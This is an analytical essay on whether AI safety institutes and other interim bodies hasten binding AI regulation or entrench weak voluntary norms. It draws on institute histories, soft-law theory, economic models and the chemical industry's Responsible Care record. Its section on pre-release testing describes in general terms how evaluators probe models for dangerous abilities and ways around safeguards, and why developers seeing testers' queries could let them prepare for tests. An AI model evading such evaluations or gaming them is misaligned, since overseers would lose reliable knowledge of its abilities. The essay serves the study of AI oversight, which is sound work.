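# Interim institutions before binding AI regulation: do they speed up oversight or entrench weak norms?

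## What an interim institution is

An interim institution is a body that advises, analyses, tests or sets standards in a field before a law creates a regulator with power to compel. Such bodies have existed in medicines, data protection, telecoms and nuclear energy. The newest are the AI safety institutes, government technical bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without any power to compel companies. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. An institution is "interim" if it operates before such a law exists, even if its founders don't think of it as temporary. The law may take decades to arrive, or may never arrive.

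Unlike a regulator, an interim institution cannot compel companies to comply. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press uses car safety as a comparison, describing how the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the measurements and prescribes national standards. An interim institution could run the same tests, publish the measurements and even draft the standards, but no manufacturer would have to meet them.

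Industry associations also write codes and run tests, but their members pay for them and choose their leaders, while an interim institution answers to a government. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) think it likely that public status helped the institutes negotiate access to models, because a company that turns a government down risks stricter rules later. They add that public status may have lowered the danger of capture, in which an interest group bends a public body to its own ends. Both are judgements rather than findings, made when the oldest institute was less than a year old.

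An interim institution also differs from a one-off inquiry, whose members take evidence, submit a report and disband. The report on AI risks that President Trump has commissioned from his council of science advisers is work of this kind. An interim institution keeps its staff and records and repeats its measurements each year, which matters a good deal because measurements of AI soon go out of date.

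### Advising, testing and writing standards

Some interim institutions exist mainly to advise on a future law. This was one of the British institute's purposes from the start. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, states that it "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". Ministers still expected the institute's research to inform the country's regulatory framework, reasoning that a government cannot write good rules for a technology it does not understand.

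Other bodies mainly test products. The US counterpart of the British institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

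Writing standards is the function with the widest influence. In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to making AI systems more trustworthy. Araujo and colleagues report that by the spring of 2024 Japan had aligned its own AI guidelines for business with the framework, even though it was voluntary.

A single body may combine these functions. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (the Trump administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence), opened in 2017 and revised in September 2026, lists research, testing, guidelines and standards as parts of one programme. Britain's AI Security Institute moved towards combining them in October 2026. Drawing on three years of testing, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offered to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards. It said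 that the institute's staff were "not seeking to mandate requirements".

It makes sense for the same institution to test models and draft safety standards, because a standard needs a method of measurement and the testers have one. The arrangement is also awkward, because the same small staff depends on companies for access to their models while drafting the norms those companies are to follow.

### Binding regulation and soft law

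Binding regulation means legal rules that a public authority can enforce with orders, penalties or refusal of a licence. The European Union's AI Office has such powers. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) points out that the office, unlike the national institutes, can request information from AI model providers and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

Soft law consists of written norms, such as guidelines, codes and pledges, that no authority can enforce as law. One example is the voluntary safety pact that President Trump asked leading AI companies to join in September 2026. According to ABC News, his administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance.

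The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. Araujo and colleagues describe the codes of practice that accompany the EU's AI Act as not legally binding. However, a company that follows a code is presumed to comply with the Act, while a company that ignores it has to prove compliance in a more burdensome way. The codes are therefore soft norms backed by law. The NIST framework has no such backing, so it would be a mistake to treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

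Two further terms describe how soft arrangements turn into hard ones. Codification means giving an existing body or voluntary norm a basis in statute, with or without new powers. For example, a parliament can write an institute into law, with a secure budget and a formal mandate, and still leave it unable to demand access to any model.

Carry-over means the rules, staff, files and methods that pass from an interim institution to the regulator that follows. Inspect, the British institute's software for running model tests, is a plausible candidate. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). If one of those countries creates an AI regulator, its inspectors may well start with the tests they already have, including any blind spots in them.

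### How interim institutions end

An interim institution can end in four ways. In the first, the legislature gives it powers and it becomes the regulator. Araujo and colleagues suggest that combining expertise and enforcement in one body could make the rules more technically sound. In the second, a new regulator absorbs it, and the result depends heavily on how many of its staff stay.

In the third case, the institution carries on, either beside a law or instead of one. Araujo and colleagues lean towards having it work beside a law in most countries, with the institute studying the models and advising while another agency enforces the law. The work inside the institute could look much the same either way, with the same people running the same tests, but the arrangements differ in whether anyone outside has the authority to act on a bad result.

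In the fourth, the government abolishes it, whether or not a statute replaces it. Some bodies are more exposed to this than others because of how they are funded. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, noted that the British institute had money secured until 2030, while the American one depended on yearly allocations and therefore on the makeup of Congress.

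Renaming an interim institution does not end it, though it can look that way. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then in 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### AI safety institutes

Araujo and colleagues wrote the standard description of these institutes as a type. They studied what they call the first wave, the British, American and Japanese bodies of 2023 and 2024. Their history starts in April 2023, when the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its institute the same month, and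 Japan followed in February 2024.

All three bodies were part of government, each in or under a ministry, but none had regulatory powers. They were technical, and those in Britain and the United States hired well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback. Their mandate was limited to the safety of advanced AI, mainly frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time).

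The institutes' work centred on model evaluations. An evaluation is a set of tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it can help a novice with a cyberattack or whether a user can persuade it to ignore its safeguards. Araujo and colleagues sort the rest of the institutes' activity into research, standards and cooperation, and find that evaluations play a part in all three. The institutes were unequal, however. When Araujo and colleagues wrote, only the British institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

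Araujo and colleagues argue that having no power to compel kept the institutes small, quick and clear of political fights. The Centre for Future Generations argues that when a technology is very uncertain, a government should first gather information and build the capacity to move to firm rules later. An institute can, on this view, prepare for those rules without being the body that makes them. These arguments explain the design reasonably well, but they don't establish that firm rules ever follow.

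The EU's AI Office is an exception because it fits the definition of a regulator rather than an interim institution. Its original task was to implement the AI Act, and the European Commission later gave it the duties of a safety institute. The Centre for Future Generations doubted that one office could do both jobs. More than 104 days after its launch, the office had not hired a head for its AI safety unit, whereas the British body had published its first progress report after 81 days. A few months of recruitment are weak evidence about institutional design, but the comparison shows that an institution can gain legal power and technical capacity at different times.

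### Testing before release

Testing before release means people outside the company examine a model before customers can use it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes in unusual detail how this works.

Before the model arrives, staff design the tests, decide how to score them and outline the report, since a release may be close and there will be little time to argue about method. They also run the tests on publicly available models for comparison.

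Once testers have access, they test the model in tiers. The light tier uses automated questions and tasks, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the results suggest a jump in some dangerous ability, testers spend another one to two weeks on a standard tier, looking for better ways to draw the ability out and new ways around the safeguards. A large jump or a worrying finding leads to an elevated tier of several weeks. Specialists then probe the model at length, and the institute may study how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute described these tiers as an ideal it was still working towards.

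The institute's role ends when it reports to the developer. The UK government stated in the founding paper that the institute would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions.

Testers can get much of what they need only from the developer. The AI Security Institute asks for a version of the model trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and access to fine-tuning, which is additional training on a narrow task. When a model refuses a request, testers learn something about its safeguards but very little about its underlying abilities. They also want to talk with the company's own evaluators, see the results of its internal tests, and have enough time. They may want the company to promise not to log their questions, since a developer that could read them could prepare for the test.

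This is why testing before release rests on consent. After release, an institute can buy access to a model like any other customer. Before release, the model sits on the company's own machines, and a body without legal powers can only ask for access. In the United States, the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 encourages early access for the government but still does not require it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by another law firm, puts that access at up to 30 days before a model goes to selected partners. It also quotes a clause that rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. By the British estimates of 2024, testing a model that triggered every tier in turn could easily take all 30 days.

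Testers can get extensive access to models through developers' consent. NIST says that developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, access that the British testers called essential. Consent can also lapse, as in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

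Seventeen days is not long, and the same two writers credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests of this kind. But the institute had no legal means of getting the models during that time, and the consent it lacked had to come partly from a foreign government. A regulator with a right of access could at least have issued an order.

### The question and three answers

One view is that interim institutions bring binding oversight sooner, because legislators who are ready to act already have trained staff, working methods and a body of evidence to draw on. The opposite view is that they entrench weak voluntary norms, because voluntary cooperation that looks good enough removes the pressure for a statute. A third view is that neither effect is inherent, and that the outcome depends on how the founders designed the institution and on outside events, such as a disaster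 or a scandal.

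## The case that interim bodies bring binding rules sooner

In the optimistic view, binding rules are delayed partly because legislators are reluctant to regulate a technology they do not understand. A government can set up an interim institution without waiting for them. The institution's staff learn how the technology works and try out ways of testing it, and the norms they write give negotiators a text to start from. Some companies follow those norms early. Since they have already paid to comply, they lose little from a law and may want one that binds their competitors. Meanwhile, the staff reach the limits of voluntary cooperation and start asking for legal powers.

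If this argument is right, a country with an interim institution should get binding regulation earlier than it otherwise would have. Supporters can cite Britain, where a committee vetted new medicines before the law required licences. The argument can hold even if some of its steps fail. Building up knowledge speeds up a law only if ignorance was delaying it, but a ready text, a friendly company or an ambitious agency could each help on its own.

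This view of AI governance predates the first AI safety institute. *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), a comment published by the British foreign-affairs think tank Chatham House, conceded that neither the Bletchley Park summit nor the planned institute would deliver an international regulatory framework. It still argued that they "can be important first steps", partly because they could help governments that knew little about AI catch up.

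### Ignorance and delay

The British government gave ignorance as a reason for waiting to regulate. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023) asked how anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand", and announced the AI Safety Institute instead of a law. But he introduced that question with the words "in any case", after saying that his government would always lean towards encouraging innovation as a matter of principle. A government that would rather not regulate can easily plead ignorance, so this is weak evidence that ignorance was the real obstacle.

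In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the idea that we do not understand AI "overly bleak" and said it ignored a great deal of research on how AI works and what it does.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by people from industry, universities and civil society, found no consensus on which risks from frontier models were most pressing. It also found major uncertainty about what future systems could do and how to evaluate them, and therefore about what a law should require.

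Gaps like these block only some laws. A parliament can't sensibly set a pass mark for a test that nobody has validated, but it can make companies disclose which tests they run. California, New York and Illinois did roughly that with their transparency laws. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, recalls his company's support for these laws. The plan was for them to produce evidence that legislators could later use to write rules aimed at the most worrying risks. These laws were light but binding, and they did part of the job that the argument assigns to an interim institution.

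Delay also has causes that testing can't remove. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina that draws on interviews with people involved, examines why visible measures came before enforceable ones. The state's executive could create inventories of AI systems and oversight teams on its own authority, but public enforcement and a right for individuals to sue required the legislature to act. A statute also had to survive court challenges, and there was less demand for one in advance because its value would appear mainly after someone had been harmed. The study covers only one state, and it includes limited staff and expertise among the causes. Still, an interim institution could have supplied all the expertise North Carolina lacked without changing the division of authority.

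Legislators sometimes act before they have the relevant knowledge. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports on a bill that would let the US government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors unveiled it in July 2026 in response to a cyber incident, not to accumulated test results. The bill would still have to pass, and officials who held this power would need some way to tell which models to shut down. Lack of knowledge seems to explain why technical rules come late better than it explains why legislators don't start work on them.

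### Trained staff and tested methods

The best supported part of the argument is that interim institutions build expertise. The British institute hired specialists, developed test software that other countries now use, and worked out a procedure for examining unreleased models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a February 2025 paper, credits it with work that "pushes the science necessary for regulation forward".

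It is much less clear that the expertise produced a law. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also predicted that the government would publish a bill on frontier AI within weeks. A year later, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reported that no such law had passed. By then the institute, the best-funded of its kind, had existed for more than two years. Britain might have been even further from a law without it, but a single country's experience can't settle that.

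One reason may be that AI expertise was concentrated in the safety institute, which had no legal powers. The regulators had those powers but few specialists. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the government had allocated £400 million to the safety institute until the end of the decade, and £10 million to help existing regulators build their AI abilities. The paper proposed that the safety institute share its tools and information with the regulators, so that the knowledge would reach people able to act on it.

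Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites the institute's own account of AI trends as evidence that models were already getting ahead of their evaluators' expertise. An institution that spends three years preparing for a law may have to redo much of that work when the law comes.

A more modest version of the claim survives these objections. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, notes that governments faced with an unexpected change often draw on existing institutions and policy texts because that can be quicker than developing new ones. On this account, an interim institution helps a government reach a workable law sooner once the will to legislate exists, though it doesn't create that will. American politics offers a hint of this. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published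 principles for regulating AI that looked to a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Federal staff had already been testing models for some time, so she was proposing to build on an existing function.

Legislators who build on existing institutions also take on their limits. Stix warns that institutions are hard to change once they exist, and that early ones can "constrain" later governance as well as "catalyse" it. A law that grew out of the present institutes would probably be strong on testing models before release and weaker on harms that appear only in use.

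### Soft law as a stage towards hard law

Scholars of international relations have worked out in some detail how voluntary norms can turn into binding ones. An influential account comes from Kenneth Abbott, a law professor, and Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, in their article of 2000 on hard and soft law in international governance. As Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, explain, Abbott and Snidal treat hardness as a matter of degree along three dimensions:

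- obligation, or how far a rule binds the parties
- precision, or how exactly it states what they must do
- delegation, or how much authority a third party has to interpret and apply it

Law is hard when it scores high on all three, and it becomes softer as any of them weakens. By this measure, even a binding treaty is soft if its wording is vague enough.

An interim institution's staff can make a norm precise while it is still voluntary, by specifying which tests to run and how to score them. A legislature then only has to make the norm binding and assign an enforcer, which is less work than writing everything at once and leaves the technical wording to people who have tried it out.

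Negotiators also find soft norms easier to agree on. Nobody risks a penalty, so the parties bargain less fiercely, and they can revise the text as they learn. Defenders of soft law add that parties sometimes promise more when they don't have to worry about enforcement. As the parties gain experience, uncertainty falls, trust grows and they become more willing to accept binding rules. Abbott and Snidal's *Pathways to international cooperation* (2004) describes this move from soft norms to binding rules as one of three routes to deeper cooperation. In the second, states begin with a binding but general framework and make it more precise over time. In the third, a few states make an agreement and others join later.

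Abbott and Snidal wrote that states have "sometimes" designed soft law as a way station to harder law, and that soft law is often "preferable on its own terms". A voluntary norm that stays voluntary for thirty years is therefore consistent with their theory.

Shaffer and Pollack argue that the progression works only when there is little conflict over who gains and who loses. They think the parties usually want different agreements. Each would like a common rule, provided it is the rule it already follows, so that the others have to adjust. Many theorists instead assume that everyone wants the same agreement and fears that others will break it, a problem that monitoring and penalties can solve. When they disagree about the rule itself, states use soft law to weaken hard law they dislike. Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over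 genetically modified food, in which each side promoted rules to counter the other's.

Companies can't opt out of national legislation the way states can refuse to join a treaty, so a parliamentary majority can impose a rule on the losers. But the losers can lobby against it, and the winners have to care enough to lobby back, so the conflict Shaffer and Pollack describe continues in the legislature.

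Anthropic has applied the staged view to its own voluntary rules, though these are a company's norms rather than a public body's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* describes such policies as no substitute for regulation but "a prototype for it", and calls enforceable rules important because the public will want assurance that companies keep their promises. Amodei had already used the word "prototype" in remarks around the Bletchley Park summit, which Anthropic published, and he added that he did not want the policy written literally into law.

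Britain came close to directly testing whether voluntary commitments speed up binding rules. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen large companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them and establish what to do if a model crossed one. The British government reportedly planned a bill to make the existing voluntary commitments binding, but it did not pass, even though negotiators already had a text to work from. The Tony Blair Institute called the Seoul promises a "good starting point" and noted that industry supported them. It also warned that some would not translate easily into legal requirements and advised against copying any existing set of promises into primary legislation. For instance, a promise to set a threshold lets the company decide where to set it.

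### Why a company might want the law

Suppose one developer follows an interim institution's norms and spends money testing each model, while its rival spends nothing. A law requiring both to spend that amount would remove the first developer's cost disadvantage by raising the rival's costs, without adding to its own.

It may gain more than that. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, model a dominant firm surrounded by small competitors. When the competitors' costs rise, they supply less at any given price. More of the demand is then left for the dominant firm, which can charge more, sell more or both. A sufficient condition for the strategy to pay is

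$$\Delta p > \Delta AC$$

where $\Delta p$ is the rise in the price at which the dominant firm can sell its original output, and $\Delta AC$ is the rise in its own average cost. A firm that already meets the standard has $\Delta AC = 0$, so any rise in price is profit. The two economists give this very case as an example, writing that a mandatory product standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

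They used the word "predator" because they were writing about antitrust. The same mechanism might help to pass a safety law, but competition authorities have reason to distrust it, since customers usually end up paying more.

The main objection is that companies of this kind want current practice made law and nothing stricter. The example shows why if we add the assumption that prices rise enough for each developer to earn back 40 per cent of whatever the law adds to its rival's costs. The figure is arbitrary, but any share between zero and 100 per cent gives the same pattern.

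| Testing the law requires | Added cost, careful developer | Added cost, rival | Added revenue, each | Net effect, careful developer | Net effect, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 | +4 | −6 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 | 6 | +1 | −9 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 8 | −2 | −12 |

The careful developer does best when the law requires exactly what it already does. It would still prefer a stricter law to no law, up to a requirement of about 16.7, but it has no commercial reason to ask for a stricter law.

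Developers pay for testing once per model, however many customers the model has, unlike the cost this arithmetic assumes. Prices may therefore barely move unless some rivals release fewer models or leave the market. The added cost per customer also depends heavily on a developer's size. If the careful developer has 100 customers and its rival has 10, a law requiring 20 adds 0.1 per customer for the first and 2 for the second. A large company might therefore welcome a law that requires much more than it currently does, for reasons that have little to do with safety. Legislators can weaken this motive by exempting small developers, as the Tony Blair Institute recommended for Britain.

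Anthropic's record fits the objection in part. In November 2024, shortly after the American and British institutes published their tests of one of its models, Amodei said that "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024). By June 2026 he wanted the government to have legal power to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said his proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that the company would be accused of trying to lock in its dominance. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the essay containing his proposals as a way to show investors the advantages of early compliance.

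So at least one company has asked for rules that go beyond current practice. But the laws it helped pass were transparency laws, which required relatively little of a company that already published its safety policy. The stricter rules it requested in 2026 were unlikely to pass soon, so it risked little by requesting them. Amodei may have been sincere, but public statements are poor evidence of how hard a company will push when a strict bill is close to a vote.

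Supporters of the optimistic view can accept all this and still argue that a weak law is worth having, because legislators can amend a statute more easily than they can pass a new one. The definitions already exist, an agency is responsible for enforcement, and the courts may have dealt with the first challenges. Legislators can then raise a requirement from 10 to 15 by changing a number in the existing text.

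The table suggests a problem with this reply. The careful developer gains 4 from moving from no law to a requirement of 10, so it supports the law. But both it and its rival lose 3 if the requirement then rises to 15. The coalition that passed the law therefore splits when anyone tries to strengthen it, and the companies that once disagreed now both oppose the change. A weak law may also make the issue seem less urgent, as voluntary measures do in forestalling, when companies offer just enough for the pressure to fade.

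The reply fails more clearly if the weak law blocks stronger ones. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft AI bill. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the bill would write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Where states already have binding rules, such a law could leave less enforceable oversight than before. The time limit weakens this objection because it would give Congress a reason to return to the subject, but AI could change a lot in three years.

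### Asking for powers

Staff who need consent to test models have good reason to want a legal right of access, and the interruption in September 2026 gave testers at the British institute another reason. But a month later, the institute said it had no wish to mandate requirements.

The institute's origins may explain some of this reticence. Ministers created it without legislation, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports two changes to its mandate in 15 months. Officials are badly placed to campaign for a statute when ministers can change their mandate so easily.

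Some of the institute's supporters also think that regulatory powers would harm it. The Tony Blair Institute wanted Parliament to make it an independent statutory body but argued firmly against turning it into a regulator, because companies cooperate with a technical body they trust. The think tank also argued that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier British advisory body, was less effective because it never became independent as planned.

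In the United States, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and authorise its funding. Writing an institution into law makes it harder to abolish but does not necessarily give it new powers. For example, the National Data Guardian, which the Tony Blair Institute suggests as a model for Britain, has statutory independence but produces only guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers.

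## The case that interim bodies entrench weak norms

In the pessimistic view, a body without legal powers makes a binding law less likely. Companies that cooperate with it look supervised, so voters worry less and legislators turn to other problems. Sridhar (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*, applied this argument to AI when India was planning its own safety institute. She wrote that since companies could decide whether the institute's standards suited them, the arrangement "leads to the same result as self-regulation". She thought institutes could be useful alongside a regulator with enforcement powers, but India had no such regulator for AI, and she expected the institute to be the only body guiding the industry for some time.

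Sridhar was reasoning from other sectors, such as data protection, and the institutes were too new for her to measure their effects. Four mechanisms could make her right. Companies may offer just enough to keep a law away (forestalling). Early arrangements may become hard to replace (path dependence). An institution may hesitate to criticise companies whose models it needs to test. And when bargaining over a law starts, the voluntary norm may become the most that anyone can ask for (anchoring).

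### Forestalling

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model forestalling as a contest between companies and citizens. The outcome depends on how hard it is for citizens to organize, since those who want a law have to find each other, raise money and follow the details of a bill. Companies move first and choose how much to do voluntarily. Citizens see this and decide whether to campaign. The voluntary measures stand unless citizens campaign, in which case they get a law.

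Let $L$ be what the law is worth to citizens, $v$ what the voluntary measures are worth to them, and $c$ the cost of the campaign. Citizens campaign only if

$$L - v > c$$

Suppose the law is worth 100 to citizens and the campaign for it costs them 30. If companies do nothing, citizens campaign and net 70. If companies offer 50, the law would still add 50, which is more than 30, so citizens campaign anyway. If companies offer 71, the law would add only 29, so the campaign is no longer worth its cost. Companies therefore prevent the law by offering just over 70, provided this is cheaper for them than the law.

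Citizens are slightly better off in this example, with 71 instead of 70, because they save the 30 they would have spent on a campaign and lose only 29 of the protection the law would have given. Maxwell and colleagues stress this point and set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off, after counting the costs of influencing policy. This is less reassuring if the people who would have campaigned are not the people at risk. The saving then goes to a few activists, while everyone exposed to the danger loses protection.

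Citizens also have to judge the offer correctly. If it looks worth 71 but is worth 40, they don't campaign and get 40, when a campaign would have left them with 70. An interim institution could cause this mistake if its involvement made weak safeguards look thorough. It could also prevent the mistake by publishing its findings. If its reports cut the cost of a campaign from 30 to 10, because campaigners no longer had to gather the evidence themselves, companies would have to offer more than 90 to prevent the law. A body that reports mainly to the developer does little to lower that cost.

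The arithmetic also depends on the voluntary measures lasting. An AI developer can drop a promise to test each new model once legislators have lost interest, whereas a factory owner who has installed cleaner equipment has little reason to remove it.

Maxwell and colleagues tested their account on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in conservation group membership to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases as the threat increased. This supports the first half of their account, that companies do more when they fear a law, but it doesn't establish that the cuts prevented one. Membership is also a rough measure, because a bigger conservation movement can organise more boycotts and lawsuits as well as more lobbying. Innes and Sam (2008) list avoiding boycotts, avoiding future liability and hoping for fewer inspections among the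 possible motives for voluntary cuts.

One motive on their list would lead to more regulation. A company may cut its pollution to encourage a stricter standard that raises its rivals' costs, a strategy Salop and Scheffman described. Until a bill appears and each company starts to lobby, an outsider can't easily tell this company from one trying to forestall regulation. The full sequence, in which voluntary measures appear and support for a law then fades, is harder to document, though American companies' promises about online privacy may be an example.

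### The Responsible Care programme

Forestalling regulation does less harm if the voluntary measures work. Some of the most detailed evidence on whether they do comes from the American chemical industry. In October 1989 its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched the Responsible Care programme. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent over the 1980s.

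*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme as ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

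King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants above a certain size must report their emissions. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and line of business.

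Members were dirtier than other companies in their sectors when the programme began, and they improved more slowly than non-members afterwards. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. It improved faster after 1990 than before, but the members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done most to improve companies that had not joined, perhaps because it drew attention to them.

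The finding of slower improvement is not entirely secure. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or plants, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. This check relied only on the few companies that joined or left partway through. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that membership did harm, but they are more confident that it did no good.

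Later researchers tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 using instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but have no direct effect on how much a given plant pollutes. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite this result and King and Lenox's as evidence that voluntary programmes can be counter-productive.

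The same two economists found better results for accidents than for pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that participation improved safety. One possible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the damage from pollution falls on other people. If so, voluntary AI norms should work better against the theft of a developer's model than against harms to strangers.

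Responsible Care also became stricter. In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outside parties would verify a new security programme. In 2005 Responsible Care required every participant to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credited his work with Lenox with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

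So the weak version was not permanent, but mandatory certification took about 16 years to arrive. Researchers could expose the weakness only because a law already required plants to report their emissions. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Testers of unreleased AI models have no comparable public register to check a developer's account against.

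### Path dependence

A weak norm can be hard to replace even when people know it is weak. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) defines path dependence as a process in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder.

He illustrates it with a large urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again rises from one half to two thirds, and after a second red it rises to three quarters. The proportions eventually settle. They could settle at almost any mix, but the early draws have most of the influence on which one. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, adding one more hardly changes the proportions.

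Pierson takes four causes of this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology. All four have plausible counterparts in AI testing:

- Set-up costs: an institution that has paid for test software and specialist staff gets more from that spending by continuing to use them.
- Learning: testers and companies become better at whatever procedure they already follow.
- Coordination: a method is worth more when others use it too, as several national institutes do with the British software Inspect.
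- Expectations: companies prepare for the standard they think will win, which helps it win.

Pierson thinks the problem is worse in politics than in markets. A poor public institution rarely has a competitor that people can switch to, as they can with a poor product. Its results are hard to measure, so people may not notice that it is failing. Politicians who bear the burden of a change now will often be out of office when the benefits arrive. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 refused to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem" in 2010.

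Another of Pierson's reasons fits AI safety institutes badly. He argues that politicians often make institutions hard to change on purpose, so that their opponents can't undo them. But the British and American institutes had no statute behind them, and governments renamed and redirected them with little difficulty. If anything about them is hard to change, it is more likely to be the test methods and the habits of companies that have organised their work around those methods.

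Path dependence would entrench an early strict law as well as an early weak norm, so the pessimists need a separate reason to expect the first norm to be weak. They have a fairly good one, which is that a body without powers can get companies to follow only norms they are willing to accept.

Governments can also change course by using their authority to make everyone switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's adoption of the metric system, which he considers a modest case because the switching costs were low. Making an existing voluntary test compulsory would probably be easy for the same reason. Moving from voluntary tests to licensing would be much harder, because a licensing authority needs pass marks, an appeals process and people who can defend a refusal in court.

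### Dependence on companies for access

An institution that needs a company's consent to test its unreleased models has to consider, when it writes up one test, whether the company will agree to the next. Even honest staff may soften a sentence, hold back a finding until the company has fixed the fault, or focus on risks the company is happy to discuss. There are only a few frontier developers, so losing access to one would remove a large part of what the institution exists to study.

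King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". These overseers must be outside the industry to judge fairly, and they must know enough to judge individual companies. An AI safety institute is outside the industry, but it depends on the companies it would have to criticise for information about unreleased models.

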